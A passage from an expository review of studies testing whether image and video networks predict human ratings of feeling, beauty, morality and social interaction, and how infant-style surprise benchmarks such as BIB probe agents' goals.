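where $P_{-i}$ contains the features of all the other photographs, $Y_{-i}$ their average ratings, and $P_i$ the features of the photograph left out. Suppose a network has only one feature, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three photographs that people rate 2, 4 and 6. Without a penalty, the best line rises by 2 rating points per unit of the feature. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the slope is $4/(2+0.5) = 1.6$, so a fourth photograph with the value 0.5 gets a predicted rating of 4.8 instead of 5. The penalty only makes the prediction more cautious here, but with 5,830 features and 900 photographs it is what stops the regression from fitting accidents. Conwell and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on one older network and then left that network out of the main analysis.

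The last step allows for the fact that no model can predict noise in the ratings. Split the raters into two random halves, average each half's ratings, and correlate the two sets of averages. Suppose the result is 0.905. Half the raters give noisier averages than all of them do, so the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, raises this to a reliability of 0.95 for the full group. The score is then

$$\frac{r(y,\hat y)^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

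If the predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.80, the score is $0.64/0.9025$, or 0.71. The network accounts for about 71% of the variance that any model could explain.

This correction is a little generous. Averages with a reliability of 0.95 can correlate with a perfect, noise-free predictor at up to $\sqrt{0.95}$, so the usual correction divides by the reliability itself, which gives 0.67 in the example. The two corrections give almost the same result when hundreds of people agree closely, but they differ more when ratings are noisier.

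### Valence, arousal and beauty

The main photographs were the same 900 as in the 2024 beauty study. They come from a set called OASIS and show people, animals, objects and scenes. A group of 822 people had rated the photographs for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how strongly they stir the viewer), and another 751 people had rated them for beauty. A second set of more than 500 pictures, including artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings, had only beauty ratings.

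Conwell and colleagues began with 72 networks trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into named categories. On OASIS, the networks explained an average of 51% of the explainable variance in arousal, 45% in valence and 57% in beauty. On the second set, they explained 61% for beauty, but that set's reliability was only 0.86, and the usual correction would lower the 61% to about 52%.

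Valence is the closest of these ratings to a judgement of good and bad. It was the hardest to predict, even though its group averages were the most reliable. The average network's predictions matched the group's average ratings better than 78% of individual raters did for arousal, 74% for beauty and only 17% for valence. These comparisons favour the networks, because the regression was fitted to the group average while the people were only reporting their own feelings.

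Training improved the predictions a lot, and none of the 72 networks did worse than an untrained copy of itself on any of the ratings. Within the trained networks, the correlation between predicted and real ratings rose by about 0.42 from the first layer to the last. Simpler measurements of the picture also predict ratings less well. *SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which overall properties such as colour and texture explained about 20% of the variance in valence, though that work used different pictures. Information about the ratings is therefore more explicit in a trained network than in an untrained one or in the pixels.

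The networks did worst on pictures of people, where social and evaluative concepts would matter most. In OASIS, predictions correlated with ratings at 0.76 for landscapes but only 0.61 for pictures of people. A network could plausibly predict the appeal of a landscape from water, greenery and open sky. But pictures of two people embracing and of two people wrestling may contain much the same bodies and limbs, and viewers' feelings about them depend on how the two people relate to each other.

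### What labels and captions add

ImageNet's labels are a form of language leakage, so the results above do not show what a network can learn from pictures alone. Conwell and colleagues also tested 22 networks trained on ImageNet pictures by self-supervision. These networks' predictions had an average correlation of 0.688 with the ratings, compared with 0.685 for networks trained with labels, and the difference was not significant. The next table gives the result for the best network of each kind, averaged over the three OASIS ratings and the beauty ratings of the second set.

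| Language in training | Training data | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion pictures | 0.688 |
| Category labels | 14 million pictures | 0.729 |
| Captions | 400 million pictures with captions | 0.870 |

Pegler and colleagues cite the study as reporting values of about 0.73 for vision-only models and up to 0.87 for models trained on pictures and language. Both numbers are in the original, but the 0.73 comes from a network trained on category labels. The figure for text-free training is 0.69. The difference between 0.73 and 0.69 could be chance, since it was not significant when Conwell and colleagues resampled the raters.

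Learning categories may still help a network predict people's feelings about images. Among 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same pictures of indoor scenes but for different tasks, those trained to classify objects and scenes predicted feelings best, ahead of those trained to find edges or estimate depth. Conwell and colleagues point out that self-supervised networks may learn categories implicitly, and that the features that make feelings decodable may be the same ones that make categories decodable. For example, a network that groups pictures of snakes together without the word "snake" already has most of the information needed to predict that people will dislike a new picture of a snake.

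The caption-trained network's lead is harder to interpret, because it was also trained on far more varied pictures than most of the others. In their 2024 study of beauty, Conwell and colleagues removed this difference by comparing networks of the same design, all trained on the same 15 million pictures. Some learned from the pictures alone, some by matching pictures to captions, and some by both methods. Training with captions instead of pictures alone made no reliable difference, while combining the two methods added about 7 percentage points. Captions had a slightly larger effect in the 2025 paper, which averages over all the ratings. There, caption training beat picture-only training by 4 or 5 points in two of the three network sizes.

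Captions alone predicted beauty much less well than pictures did. In the 2024 study, a program described each photograph, and a language model's encodings of the descriptions explained 39% of the explainable variance in beauty ratings. Better captions and a better language model raised this to 60%, compared with 83% for the reference picture encoder. A good writer's captions might close some of the gap, but much of what predicts beauty evidently doesn't depend on putting the picture into words.

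Another reason to discount the caption-trained networks is that people who post photographs online often caption them with phrases like "a beautiful sunset." A network trained to match such captions learns directly from people's evaluations, so its 87% doesn't show that it worked out from the pictures what people find beautiful.

### Where the evaluation comes from

The self-supervised networks had no such help, yet a regression on the activity of the best one still predicted about two thirds of the explainable variance in people's feelings. The regression supplies the information about which scenes are good and which are bad, so this result doesn't show that the network had learned it. If every rating were reversed, so that the most pleasant picture got the lowest score, and the regression were fitted again, each weight would change sign and the fit would be equally good. The network's activity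 contains a direction along which pictures vary from pleasant to unpleasant, but nothing in the activity marks either end as the better one.

The same is true of any linear probe, including one that separates dogs from cats, but it matters more for evaluative concepts. Swapping the words "dog" and "cat" leaves the grouping intact, and the grouping is what the network has learned. An evaluative concept also includes which end of the scale is better. A network that ordered all scenes correctly along the scale, but had no indication of which end was better, would have learned what people's feelings depend on without learning the evaluation.

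Conwell and colleagues also refitted the regression to one person's ratings at a time, using the same frozen networks. Predicted beauty ratings correlated with the person's actual ratings at 0.43 on average, ranging from −0.08 for the least predictable rater to 0.67 for the most predictable. People with more typical tastes were easier to predict. The network's activity was the same for every rater, and only the fitted weights differed, so these results can't show whose taste the network would share if it had an evaluation of its own.

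The fitted weights also transferred poorly from one kind of picture to another. Weights fitted to beauty ratings of landscapes in one set predicted the ratings of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46, but weights fitted to faces predicted the beauty ratings of OASIS pictures with a correlation of only 0.06. This is partly because a regression fitted only to faces cannot learn how much a waterfall adds to a picture's beauty. But the result still counts against the idea that the networks contain a single general quantity, "beauty", that any set of ratings would uncover.

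One could instead test for causal use by shifting the network's activity along the pleasant–unpleasant direction and checking what changes. It is hard to say what should change in an image encoder, because its output is another list of numbers and it neither seeks nor avoids anything. Models that combine vision with language can give ratings when asked. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), the best such model's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.80 and 0.88 on average across three sets of pictures. However, that model had learned from text which words go with which end of the scale.

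Conwell and colleagues call their networks "affectless" and do not claim that they evaluate anything. They use the networks to argue that much of what people feel on seeing a picture could come from perception, with little need for deliberate thought. The result supports a more modest conclusion about the networks themselves, that training on pictures alone gives them features that separate scenes much as human feelings do. A system that later received rewards or a few ratings would therefore not have to learn those features from scratch.

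### Training networks on people's feelings

An experiment by Pegler and colleagues shows how few ratings are enough to train a network to score pictures for fear. They wanted to choose pictures for treating people with a fear of spiders, and used 313 spider-related pictures that 148 spider-fearful adults had rated for fear from 0 to 100. They took four pretrained networks, replaced the output stage of each with one that produces a fear score, and trained first that stage and then the whole network. They trained on ratings from half of the raters and tested on ratings from the other half, using pictures that the network had not seen.

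The best results came from DINOv2, a self-supervised network. Its predictions were off by 9.8 points on average, compared with about 15 points for always guessing the average rating, and explained 61% of the variance. DINOv2 and the other transformer network had made half of their eventual improvement after 45 to 59 pictures. Heatmaps suggested that the predictions depended mostly on the spiders, not the background. Errors were largest for pictures that were hardly frightening or extremely frightening.

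This is weaker evidence that an evaluative concept emerges by itself than a regression on a frozen network would be, because training on the fear ratings changed every layer, much as training on human judgements changed the tuned video model in the PHASE experiment. The version that trained only the output stage avoids this problem, and its errors with DINOv2 levelled off at the same 9.8 points. The frozen network therefore already had nearly all the information the task needed, but that may have been little more than how large, close and visible the spider is.

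The ratings play an even larger part in *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, where Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) imitated Pavlovian conditioning. They added a "valence module" to a frozen network that had learned object categories from ImageNet labels, and trained the module on human ratings of video frames and photographs. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.40 and 0.44. They then showed the network pairs of pictures. A striped patch tilted at 45 degrees always appeared beside a very unpleasant photograph, and one tilted at 135 degrees beside a very pleasant one. The network had to predict the photograph's valence.

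Before this training, the network rated both patches near the middle of a nine-point scale when they appeared alone. Afterwards, it rated the first 2.3 and the second 8.0. It also gave similar ratings to patches with similar tilts, much as people's conditioned fear of one object spreads to similar objects. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the photographs' valences.

The experiment shows how a value can spread from one picture to another, but the value came from human ratings. The network was trained to predict the photograph's rating, and the tilt of the patch indicated whether that rating would be high or low. Nothing pleasant or unpleasant happened to the network. Leem and colleagues also report that a decoder for the tilt, fitted before conditioning, fell from perfect accuracy to chance afterwards, and they conclude that an emotional code had overwritten the tilt. That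 can't be quite right, because the network still gave the two tilts very different ratings. The information had probably changed form, so that a newly fitted decoder would have found it.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* addresses emergence more directly. It examined single units in networks trained only to recognise objects and found that units in deeper layers distinguished more sharply between emotional categories of pictures. Training used no ratings, but it did use object labels, and the researchers relied on human ratings to sort the pictures into categories. The finding therefore also leaves open where the evaluation comes from.

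### Moral ratings of photographs

People's feelings about a picture are at best indirect evidence about harm. A more direct test would be whether a model can predict moral ratings. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) provides 2,941 suitable photographs, with over 820,000 judgements from 2,716 people. The ratings cover valence, arousal, how immoral or moral the content is, and how relevant it is to each of five moral values, including care and fairness.

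No published study appears to have predicted these ratings from a network trained only by self-supervision. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) came closest in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, where they wanted to find offensive pictures in large datasets. They excluded photographs with middling moral ratings and trained classifiers to distinguish the 962 rated bad from the 712 rated good.

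| Network | Language in training | Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, smaller ImageNet | Category labels | Linear probe | 78% |
| ResNet50, larger ImageNet | Category labels | Linear probe | 82% |
| ResNet50, CLIP | Captions | Learned text prompt | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | Captions | Learned text prompt | 96% |

Always answering "bad" would be right 57% of the time. The label-trained networks clearly do better, and they had no moral training before the probe. But their labels taught them to recognise things, and a network that recognises guns can classify many of these photographs correctly without representing the harm guns do to people. The caption-trained networks' lead could come from language, training data or readout, since they differ from the others in all three. Given how little labels mattered for ratings of feeling, a self-supervised network might well score close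 to 80% here too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Other work on moral judgements of pictures relies on language more explicitly. *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022) trained a classifier on text about immoral acts and applied it to pictures through CLIP, so its moral standard came entirely from text. *MoralCLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's picture encoder on the SMID ratings. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) note in *Visual moral inference and communication* that automated moral inference has typically used language models with text input. This may explain why the text-free test is missing.

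*MoralNet* (2025) describes a network trained to sort photographs into moral categories. Its accuracy on new pictures was 0.274, compared with 0.236 for a model that used only object features. Even with moral labels to learn from, the network gained little accuracy beyond what object features provided.

A good fit to the SMID ratings would not necessarily show that a network had learned moral concepts. The care scale runs from irrelevant to highly relevant, and pictures of either harm or care can score high. A nurse bandaging a wound and a man inflicting one could receive the same score, so a network could predict the scale perfectly without telling them apart. The morality ratings do separate good from bad, but they overlap with valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a picture is. Suppose morality and valence correlate at 0.9 across the photographs, and a network's predictions of valence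 correlate with the human valence ratings at 0.7. If the network's errors are unrelated to morality, the same predictions will correlate with the moral ratings at $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, even though the network has no information about morality beyond valence.

To find out whether image models learn anything beyond unpleasantness, researchers would have to compare photographs that are equally unpleasant but differ in wrongness, such as a flooded street and a looted one. Crone and colleagues planned to add emotional but morally neutral photographs for such comparisons.

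Some wrongs are hard to show in a photograph. Crone and colleagues observe that an assault is easy to depict, while marital infidelity requires the viewer to know who is married to whom. Their image set has fewer distinctive pictures of unfairness than of harm. Even a picture of an assault can be ambiguous, because the same image may show play-fighting, and people judge a blow struck in self-defence differently from an unprovoked one. To tell these cases apart, a network would need information about what happened before the blow.

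## Video models and human judgements of social scenes

Video can show what happened before one person hit another, so a network trained on it has information that no single photograph contains. Researchers have compared such networks with people on three tasks: rating short scenes of two people, judging which scenes are alike, and deciding whether two moving shapes are friends or enemies. Networks trained on video alone match people's similarity judgements poorly and sort the shapes only moderately well. Much of what they miss is where people stand and which way they face, which weakens the evidence that they lack social concepts.

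### How V-JEPA learns from hidden video

The V-JEPA networks learn by predicting their own features for hidden parts of a clip, rather than the pixels. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which describes the original version, tests whether this can work as the only training objective. In V-JEPA 2, a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target vectors for the missing blocks, and training reduces the absolute difference between these and the predicted vectors. Each block is two frames long and 16 pixels wide and high, so 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels give 8 × 16 × 16, or 2,048 blocks.

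Assran and colleagues argue that predicting features instead of pixels lets the network focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, without also having to predict the position of every leaf on a tree.

This could help or hurt the learning of social cues. Suppose one feature of a missing block is 1 if a hand ends up at a cup and 0 if it ends up at a phone, and in similar clips the hand goes to the cup 70% of the time. Without further information, the best guess is 1, with an average error of 0.3. If the person's gaze shows which object they will reach for, an encoder that records gaze can reduce the error to zero. But training favors recording gaze only if the slow copy gives the two outcomes different features. The slow copy follows the encoder, so a distinction the encoder never makes won't appear in the target either. A shift of gaze covers few pixels and is hard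 to predict, so training may discard it along with the leaves.

### Ratings of three-second clips

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison with people. It used 250 three-second clips of everyday social actions. At least ten people rated each clip on eight features: the size of the scene, the distance between the people, how far they face each other, whether the action is directed at an object, whether they act jointly, whether they communicate, and the clip's valence and arousal. The study tested 348 image networks, 8 video networks and more than 20 language models. The language models received one-sentence captions written by people who had watched the clips.

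The method was again regression onto ratings, fitted on 200 clips and tested on the other 50. Garcia and colleagues averaged each image network's activity over seven frames, which removes the order of events. The table gives correlations with the human ratings for the language model with the best overall average, the best image network, and the best image network trained without captions.

| Rating | Language model, human captions | Image network trained on captions (CLIP) | Image network trained on labels |
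|---|---|---|---|
| Size of scene | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Directed at an object | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Valence | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Arousal | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The image and video networks matched or beat the language model on scene layout but fell far behind it on joint action and arousal. Averaged over all the models of each type, language models did significantly better than image and video networks on joint action and arousal, and better than image networks on valence. No type was reliably ahead on the three layout ratings. The best single model for communication and object-directed action was a language model, but the average differences between language and vision models were not significant. Video networks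 beat image networks only on communication, valence and arousal.

The language models had a large advantage because they were given captions written by people who had watched the clips. These people were asked to describe the "actions and interactions" in each clip, and captions of people in conversation often contain a word like "talking". Shuffling the words in the captions made little difference to most of the predictions, so the models mostly needed the right words, not the grammar that shows who did what to whom. Masking the verbs made predictions of communication worse, but masking the nouns did not. The language models' lead therefore shows that a caption writer's choice of words contains social information, but not that a network needs language to extract that information from video.

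The study also did not test text-free training on video. All eight video networks were trained on Kinetics, a collection of clips sorted by action, and none was a V-JEPA model. Among image networks of one standard design, self-supervised training did about as well as training with labels. Networks trained on recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by infants did relatively well but fell short of the best models.

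Garcia and colleagues made the same comparison with brain scans of four people who watched the clips. Language models, which had led in the earlier comparison, were not the best type in any of the eight brain regions tested. Networks trained on labelled video did best on average in regions that process motion, bodies and objects. In the region most sensitive to motion, the leading video network's predictions correlated with the brain's responses at 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the leading image network. Video training added little in the two regions that respond selectively to social interaction, where the same two networks scored between 0.25 and 0.29 and a small set of hand-made features scored 0.26 and 0.29.

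### What body pose adds

The networks may predict the social ratings poorly because they don't encode the position and direction of bodies in a usable form. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, tested this on the same clips and five of the ratings. They used existing software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body, and averaged the positions over the clip. They then used regression to predict the ratings from the resulting 270 numbers per clip. They also reduced each person to six numbers, three for position and three for the direction they face.

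The twelve numbers for two people predicted the ratings almost as well as all 270, with a correlation 0.03 lower on average. When Qin and Isik removed depth from the same features, the correlation was 0.29 lower on average than with the full set of joints. In a flat picture, two people can overlap even though one stands several metres behind the other.

The next table compares the 270 numbers with more than 350 vision networks and gives the average improvement when Qin and Isik added the twelve numbers to a network's own features.

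| Rating | Lead of pose over the average network | Share of networks that pose beat | Gain from adding pose to a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of scene | 0.06 | 93% | 0.06 |
| Distance between people | 0.05 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Facing each other | 0.25 | 99% | 0.29 |
| Communicating | 0.07 | 76% | 0.15 |
| Acting together physically | 0.27 | 98% | 0.08 |

Pose alone had a statistically significant lead over the average network only for facing, but all five gains from adding pose to a network were significant. In the last row, pose alone beat the average network by 0.27, yet adding pose to a network raised its score by only 0.08, so the combination did worse than pose alone. The regression evidently didn't make full use of the twelve pose numbers among thousands of others, so the gains probably understate how much the networks were missing.

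Qin and Isik also checked how well each network's activity predicted the twelve numbers. Networks whose activity predicted them better also matched human ratings of facing and communication better, with correlations across networks of 0.66 and 0.52. Ratings of scene size showed no such correlation. A general difference in quality between networks would have produced one there too, so this supports the idea that pose itself matters.

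Training a network to estimate pose is not enough to make the information easy to read from its internal activity, though. The body-estimation network that Qin and Isik used produced joint positions that predicted the ratings well, but its internal activity predicted them worse than the average vision network did.

These results explain the ratings better than they explain social understanding. Whether two people face each other is a physical fact that a network can encode without representing either person as having a goal. Qin and Isik expect that judging motives and intentions requires more than information about pose.

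### Judgements of similarity

Rating scales restrict people to features that the researcher thought of. To avoid this, the same laboratory showed people three clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (Garcia and Isik, 2025), an early report on these judgements, found that language models working from captions explained more of the pattern in people's choices than image or video networks did. Of the individual ratings, intimacy explained the most, but apparently because it picked out the clips with children. A network could therefore match part of people's sense of social similarity by recognising children.

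Garcia and Isik, who tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on such judgements, also measured how well untuned networks matched them. They computed the distance between each pair of clips in a network's features and correlated these distances with how often people had grouped the two clips together. The scores are squared correlations on 50 test clips, and they can reach only about 0.21 because the participants disagreed with one another.

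| Model | Language in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, small version | None | 0.058 |
| DINO (images) | None | 0.075 |
| V-JEPA 2 | None | 0.087 |
| X3D-M (video) | Action labels | 0.124 |
| CLIP (images) | Captions | 0.127 |
| MPNet, a language model given human captions | Text | 0.134 |

All the self-supervised networks scored between 0.05 and 0.09, and the eight video networks trained to classify actions scored between 0.09 and 0.12. Action labels may help more here than they did with the ratings, possibly because participants had to "focus on what the people are doing", which is close to what an action label records. The networks also differ in design and size, so labels may not explain the whole difference.

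Garcia and Isik then trained the networks on the judgements. If people grouped clips $i$ and $j$ together and rejected clip $k$, the training error was

$$\max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two clips in the network's features. Suppose $d(i,j)$ is 0.5 and $d(i,k)$ is 0.4. The network then places the rejected clip closer, and the error is 0.3. The error reaches zero once the rejected clip is at least 0.2 further away than the matching one. A second term rewarded agreement between the network's distances and people's judgements across larger groups of clips.

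After training on 24,096 judgements of 200 clips, the small V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0.165 on the test clips, higher than the language model. When Garcia and Isik repeated the training with similarities taken from MPNet's encodings of the captions instead of human judgements, it scored only 0.123. People's judgements therefore contained information that the captions lacked, or at least that MPNet didn't extract from them. The tuned network's activity also predicted ratings of valence, arousal and dominance better than before tuning, although it wasn't trained on those ratings.

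### Helping and hindering in PHASE

The PHASE animations test whether any of this carries over to scenes without people. The untuned V-JEPA 2.1 reached 55% on them, against a chance level of 33%, and the version tuned on the similarity judgements reached 81%. The meaning of these results depends on how the clips were made and who labelled them.

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, generated the clips with a physics simulator and a planning program. Agent $i$ chooses its actions to maximise

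$$R_i = (1 - |\alpha_{ij}|)\,R(s, g_i) + \alpha_{ij}\,R(s, g_j) + C(a)$$

where $R(s,g)$ is the reward for goal $g$ in state $s$, and $C(a)$ accounts for the cost of an action. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0, the agent pursues its own goal $g_i$. If it is 1, the agent works only for the other's goal $g_j$, and if it is −1, it works only against that goal. Helping and hindering are therefore exact quantities in the simulator.

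The categories people see don't follow these quantities closely. In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) asked 308 people whether the two agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial. Neither agent had the goal of helping or hindering in 296 clips, yet the most common answer was friendly for 80 of these and adversarial for 120. For example, two agents that both want the ball at the green landmark look like collaborators even though neither is programmed to help. Malik and Isik treated people's answers as correct, and Garcia and Isik followed their set-up, so the 55% is best read as agreement with human impressions of the clips.

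Garcia and Isik compare the 55% with a recurrent network called VisualRNN, which reached 48%. Malik and Isik gave this network the exact position, speed, angle and size of every agent and object, although Garcia and Isik describe it as working from raw pixels. SocialGNN, which scored 76%, received the same information, but it processes pairs of things that touch each other, such as an agent and the ball it is pushing, and then tracks these pairs over time. Adding a list of which things were touching to VisualRNN's input didn't help. SocialGNN's accuracy fell when Malik and Isik removed the links between agents and objects but kept those between the two agents.

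So obtaining the positions is less difficult than combining them into relations. V-JEPA's lead over VisualRNN is only seven clips in a hundred, which could be chance, but V-JEPA started from pixels. Its training on ordinary video may have given it about as much usable information about these relations as a small network can learn from exact coordinates and 400 labelled examples.

The rise to 81% came from tuning on human similarity judgements, which draw on what people know about play, comfort and quarrels, so it is not strictly text-free emergence. Garcia and Isik call the transfer "zero-shot", but they fitted the final classifier to labelled PHASE clips. The untuned network may already have contained the relevant information, as they conclude, or the judgements may have trained the network to compare two agents, which it had not done before. Tuning the same network on similarity judgements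 about objects or landscapes would help separate these explanations. If that raised the PHASE score as much, the social content of the judgements would not explain the rise.

Even a high score at recognising how agents relate to each other would be weak evidence that a network represents their goals. Netanyahu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on labelled clips to recognise both the relation between the agents and each agent's goal. It got the relation right in 77% of test clips but the goal in only 41%, while people got 99% and 97%. A network can therefore often label two agents correctly as friends or enemies without identifying what either agent wants. Trying to decode goals from a frozen V-JEPA model would test more directly whether it has learned a social concept.

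### Failed and intended actions

Intention is harder to test in natural video because no simulator records what people meant to do. Videos of failures help because what happens differs from what the person was trying to do. For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2020) collected internet videos of mishaps, and annotators marked the moment when each action stopped going as intended. A network pretrained only to recognise a video's playback speed detected failures nearly as well as one pretrained on action labels, but people did much better than either.

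A model can detect a mishap without knowing what the person was trying to do. A fall usually begins with a sudden change in speed, so the rule "the movement becomes abrupt" works for many of these videos. The success of training on speed fits this rule well. The rule would mistake a goalkeeper's deliberate dive for a mishap, and it would miss a cook calmly adding salt instead of sugar. *Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2021) went further and used failures to train a network to predict what people had been trying to do.

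Predicting the next action is another way to study intention. Assran and colleagues trained a classifier on V-JEPA 2's frozen features to predict the next action in EPIC-Kitchens-100, a collection of cooking videos. The correct action was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time, a 44% relative improvement on the best earlier system. The training data somewhat favoured this test, because EPIC-Kitchens was among the datasets that guided the selection of YouTube scenes. Kitchen work also follows routines, so a network that has learned that people rinse vegetables after turning on the tap can predict the rinsing without representing a plan. A better test would use clips in which two cooks make the same movements for different purposes and then do different things.

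### Missing concepts or missing features

Video networks may match human judgements poorly because they lack social concepts, or because they lack the information about bodies and gaze that people use to form those judgements. For the ratings of short clips, the second explanation has much better support. Adding twelve numbers about position and direction improved nearly every network's prediction of the facing ratings and most networks' prediction of the communication ratings. Gaze also seems to matter. Malik and Isik also tested SocialGNN on YouTube videos in which annotators had marked where each person was looking. SocialGNN used these gaze directions as links between people and objects, and was better than networks without such links at recognising whether two people were interacting. A network trained to recognise objects performed at chance.

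The results on PHASE don't fit an explanation based only on bodies. Its agents are plain shapes with eyes, but untuned V-JEPA 2.1 still did far worse than people. Tuning on clips of real people improved its performance on the shapes too, so the gain can't have been specific to limbs and torsos. In attention maps, the untuned network focuses on a single region of each frame, such as one person's torso, while the tuned network's attention covers both people, their hands and the direction of their gaze. Such maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses, but they agree with the results on SocialGNN. The untuned network may lack an easily readable representation of how two agents relate in space and time, of which body pose is one part.

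The way researchers read the networks' features could also hide such a representation. In a separate test of action recognition, Garcia and Isik averaged V-JEPA 2.1's features over all the blocks of a clip. If they did the same for PHASE, the average mixed the features of both agents and lost the information about which agent did what. They also used a version with 86 million parameters, whereas the largest V-JEPA 2 has over a billion. The small version recognised only 78% of the actions, compared with 96% for a video network trained on action labels. A larger model with a readout that keeps the blocks separate might do better on social scenes without further training.

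No one has yet tested the concept-based explanation while controlling for pose. Garcia and Isik mention the difference between friends boxing for fun and strangers fighting angrily, which a caption can state outright. The two scenes can contain the same stances, distances and blows, so twelve numbers about position and direction would hardly distinguish them. Clips matched in this way would show whether a video network registers anything about the relation beyond the arrangement of the bodies. People would probably need more than three seconds of each clip to tell the difference, because the evidence often comes before the first punch or after the last.

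## Surprise tests borrowed from infant research

Most of the comparisons with people so far needed a regression or classifier fitted to human answers, but a surprise test uses only the predictions a network already makes. Psychologists devised the method for infants, who can't answer questions. They show an infant one kind of event until it is familiar, then show two different endings and time how long the infant looks at each, counting longer looking as surprise. For a network, researchers compare the prediction error on the two endings. Networks trained on animations of simple agents learn to predict efficient routes, but most don't predict that an agent will follow its goal when the goal moves.

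### From looking time to prediction error

In a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Reaching left was the more familiar movement, so the infants seem to have expected the hand to follow the ball. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted experiments like this one for neural networks, using silent animations of plain shapes moving around a grid seen from above.

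In one such trial, an agent starts at the bottom of the grid with a ball to its left and a cone to its right. It goes to the ball in eight familiarisation trials, and then the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the agent goes right, to the ball. In the unexpected ending, it goes left, to the cone. If $e_t(v)$ is the network's prediction error on frame $t$ of video $v$, its surprise at the video is

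$$S(v) = \max_t e_t(v)$$

The network gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the unexpected ending, so guessing scores 50%. Suppose it predicts the agent's sideways movement, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and the error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual movement.

| What the network expects | Prediction | Error if agent goes to the ball | Error if agent goes to the cone | Result |
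|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the ball | +1 | 0 | 4 | Right |
| The agent returns to the old place | −1 | 4 | 0 | Wrong |
| The agent may do either, slightly more likely the ball | +0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 | Right |

A network that only slightly favours the ball scores as well as one that firmly expects it. A score far below 50% shows that the network consistently expects the wrong thing. The swap also makes the unexpected ending look more like the familiarisation trials than the expected ending does, so a network that only matches new videos to old ones will fail.

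### The tasks and the training set

BIB has six kinds of task. In three of them, both endings show the same sort of action, but the network's surprise should be lower for one ending, either because there is a reason for the action or because nothing is known about the agent.

| Task | Familiarisation | Unexpected ending | Ending that should surprise less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent goes to one of two objects, always in about the same place | Objects swap; agent goes to the other object | Agent goes to its usual object in the new place |
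| Multi-agent | Agent prefers one of two objects, in varying places | Same agent goes to the other object | A new agent goes to the other object |
| Inaccessible goal | As above | Agent goes to the other object although it could reach both | Agent does so when barriers enclose its usual object |
| Efficient agent | Agent takes a short path round a barrier | Barrier moves or disappears; agent takes a needlessly long path | Agent takes a short path |
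| Inefficient agent | One agent moves efficiently; another makes the same detours with no barrier there | The efficient agent makes a pointless detour | The inefficient agent makes one |
| Instrumental action | Agent uses a key to remove a green barrier, then goes to an object | Agent fetches the key when no barrier is in the way | Agent goes straight to the object |

The efficiency task comes from a 1995 study by György Gergely and colleagues. Twelve-month-olds saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big one, and were surprised when it kept jumping after the obstacle was gone. BIB also includes a control in which the efficient and inefficient paths take the same time, so a network can't pass just by predicting short videos.

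Networks first learn from 28,000 background episodes. In 10,000, an agent moves to a single object. In another 10,000, it repeatedly picks the same one of two objects right beside it. The remaining 8,000 introduce replacement agents and the key. All the episodes have expected endings, so a network cannot learn to label endings as expected or unexpected. It also never sees an agent cross the grid to choose between two distant objects, so it has to combine what it learned about routes with what it learned about preferences. The episodes contain no words, but their designers programmed the agents to have stable preferences and move efficiently. Success on BIB would therefore show that a network can recombine regularities built into its training data, but not that it can discover goals in ordinary video.

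AGENT, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues published in the same year, also tests whether models expect agents to pursue objects and move efficiently. Gandhi and colleagues describe two main differences between AGENT and BIB. AGENT has no tasks with several agents, unreachable goals, tools or irrational agents. It also trains and tests models on many different splits of its data, with fairly small differences between training and test scenes, while BIB has one fixed split with larger differences. Shu and colleagues checked AGENT against adults' judgements. Networks that imitate agents' actions did worse on BIB than on AGENT, probably because BIB's test scenes differ more from its training scenes.

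### Eleven-month-olds on the same videos

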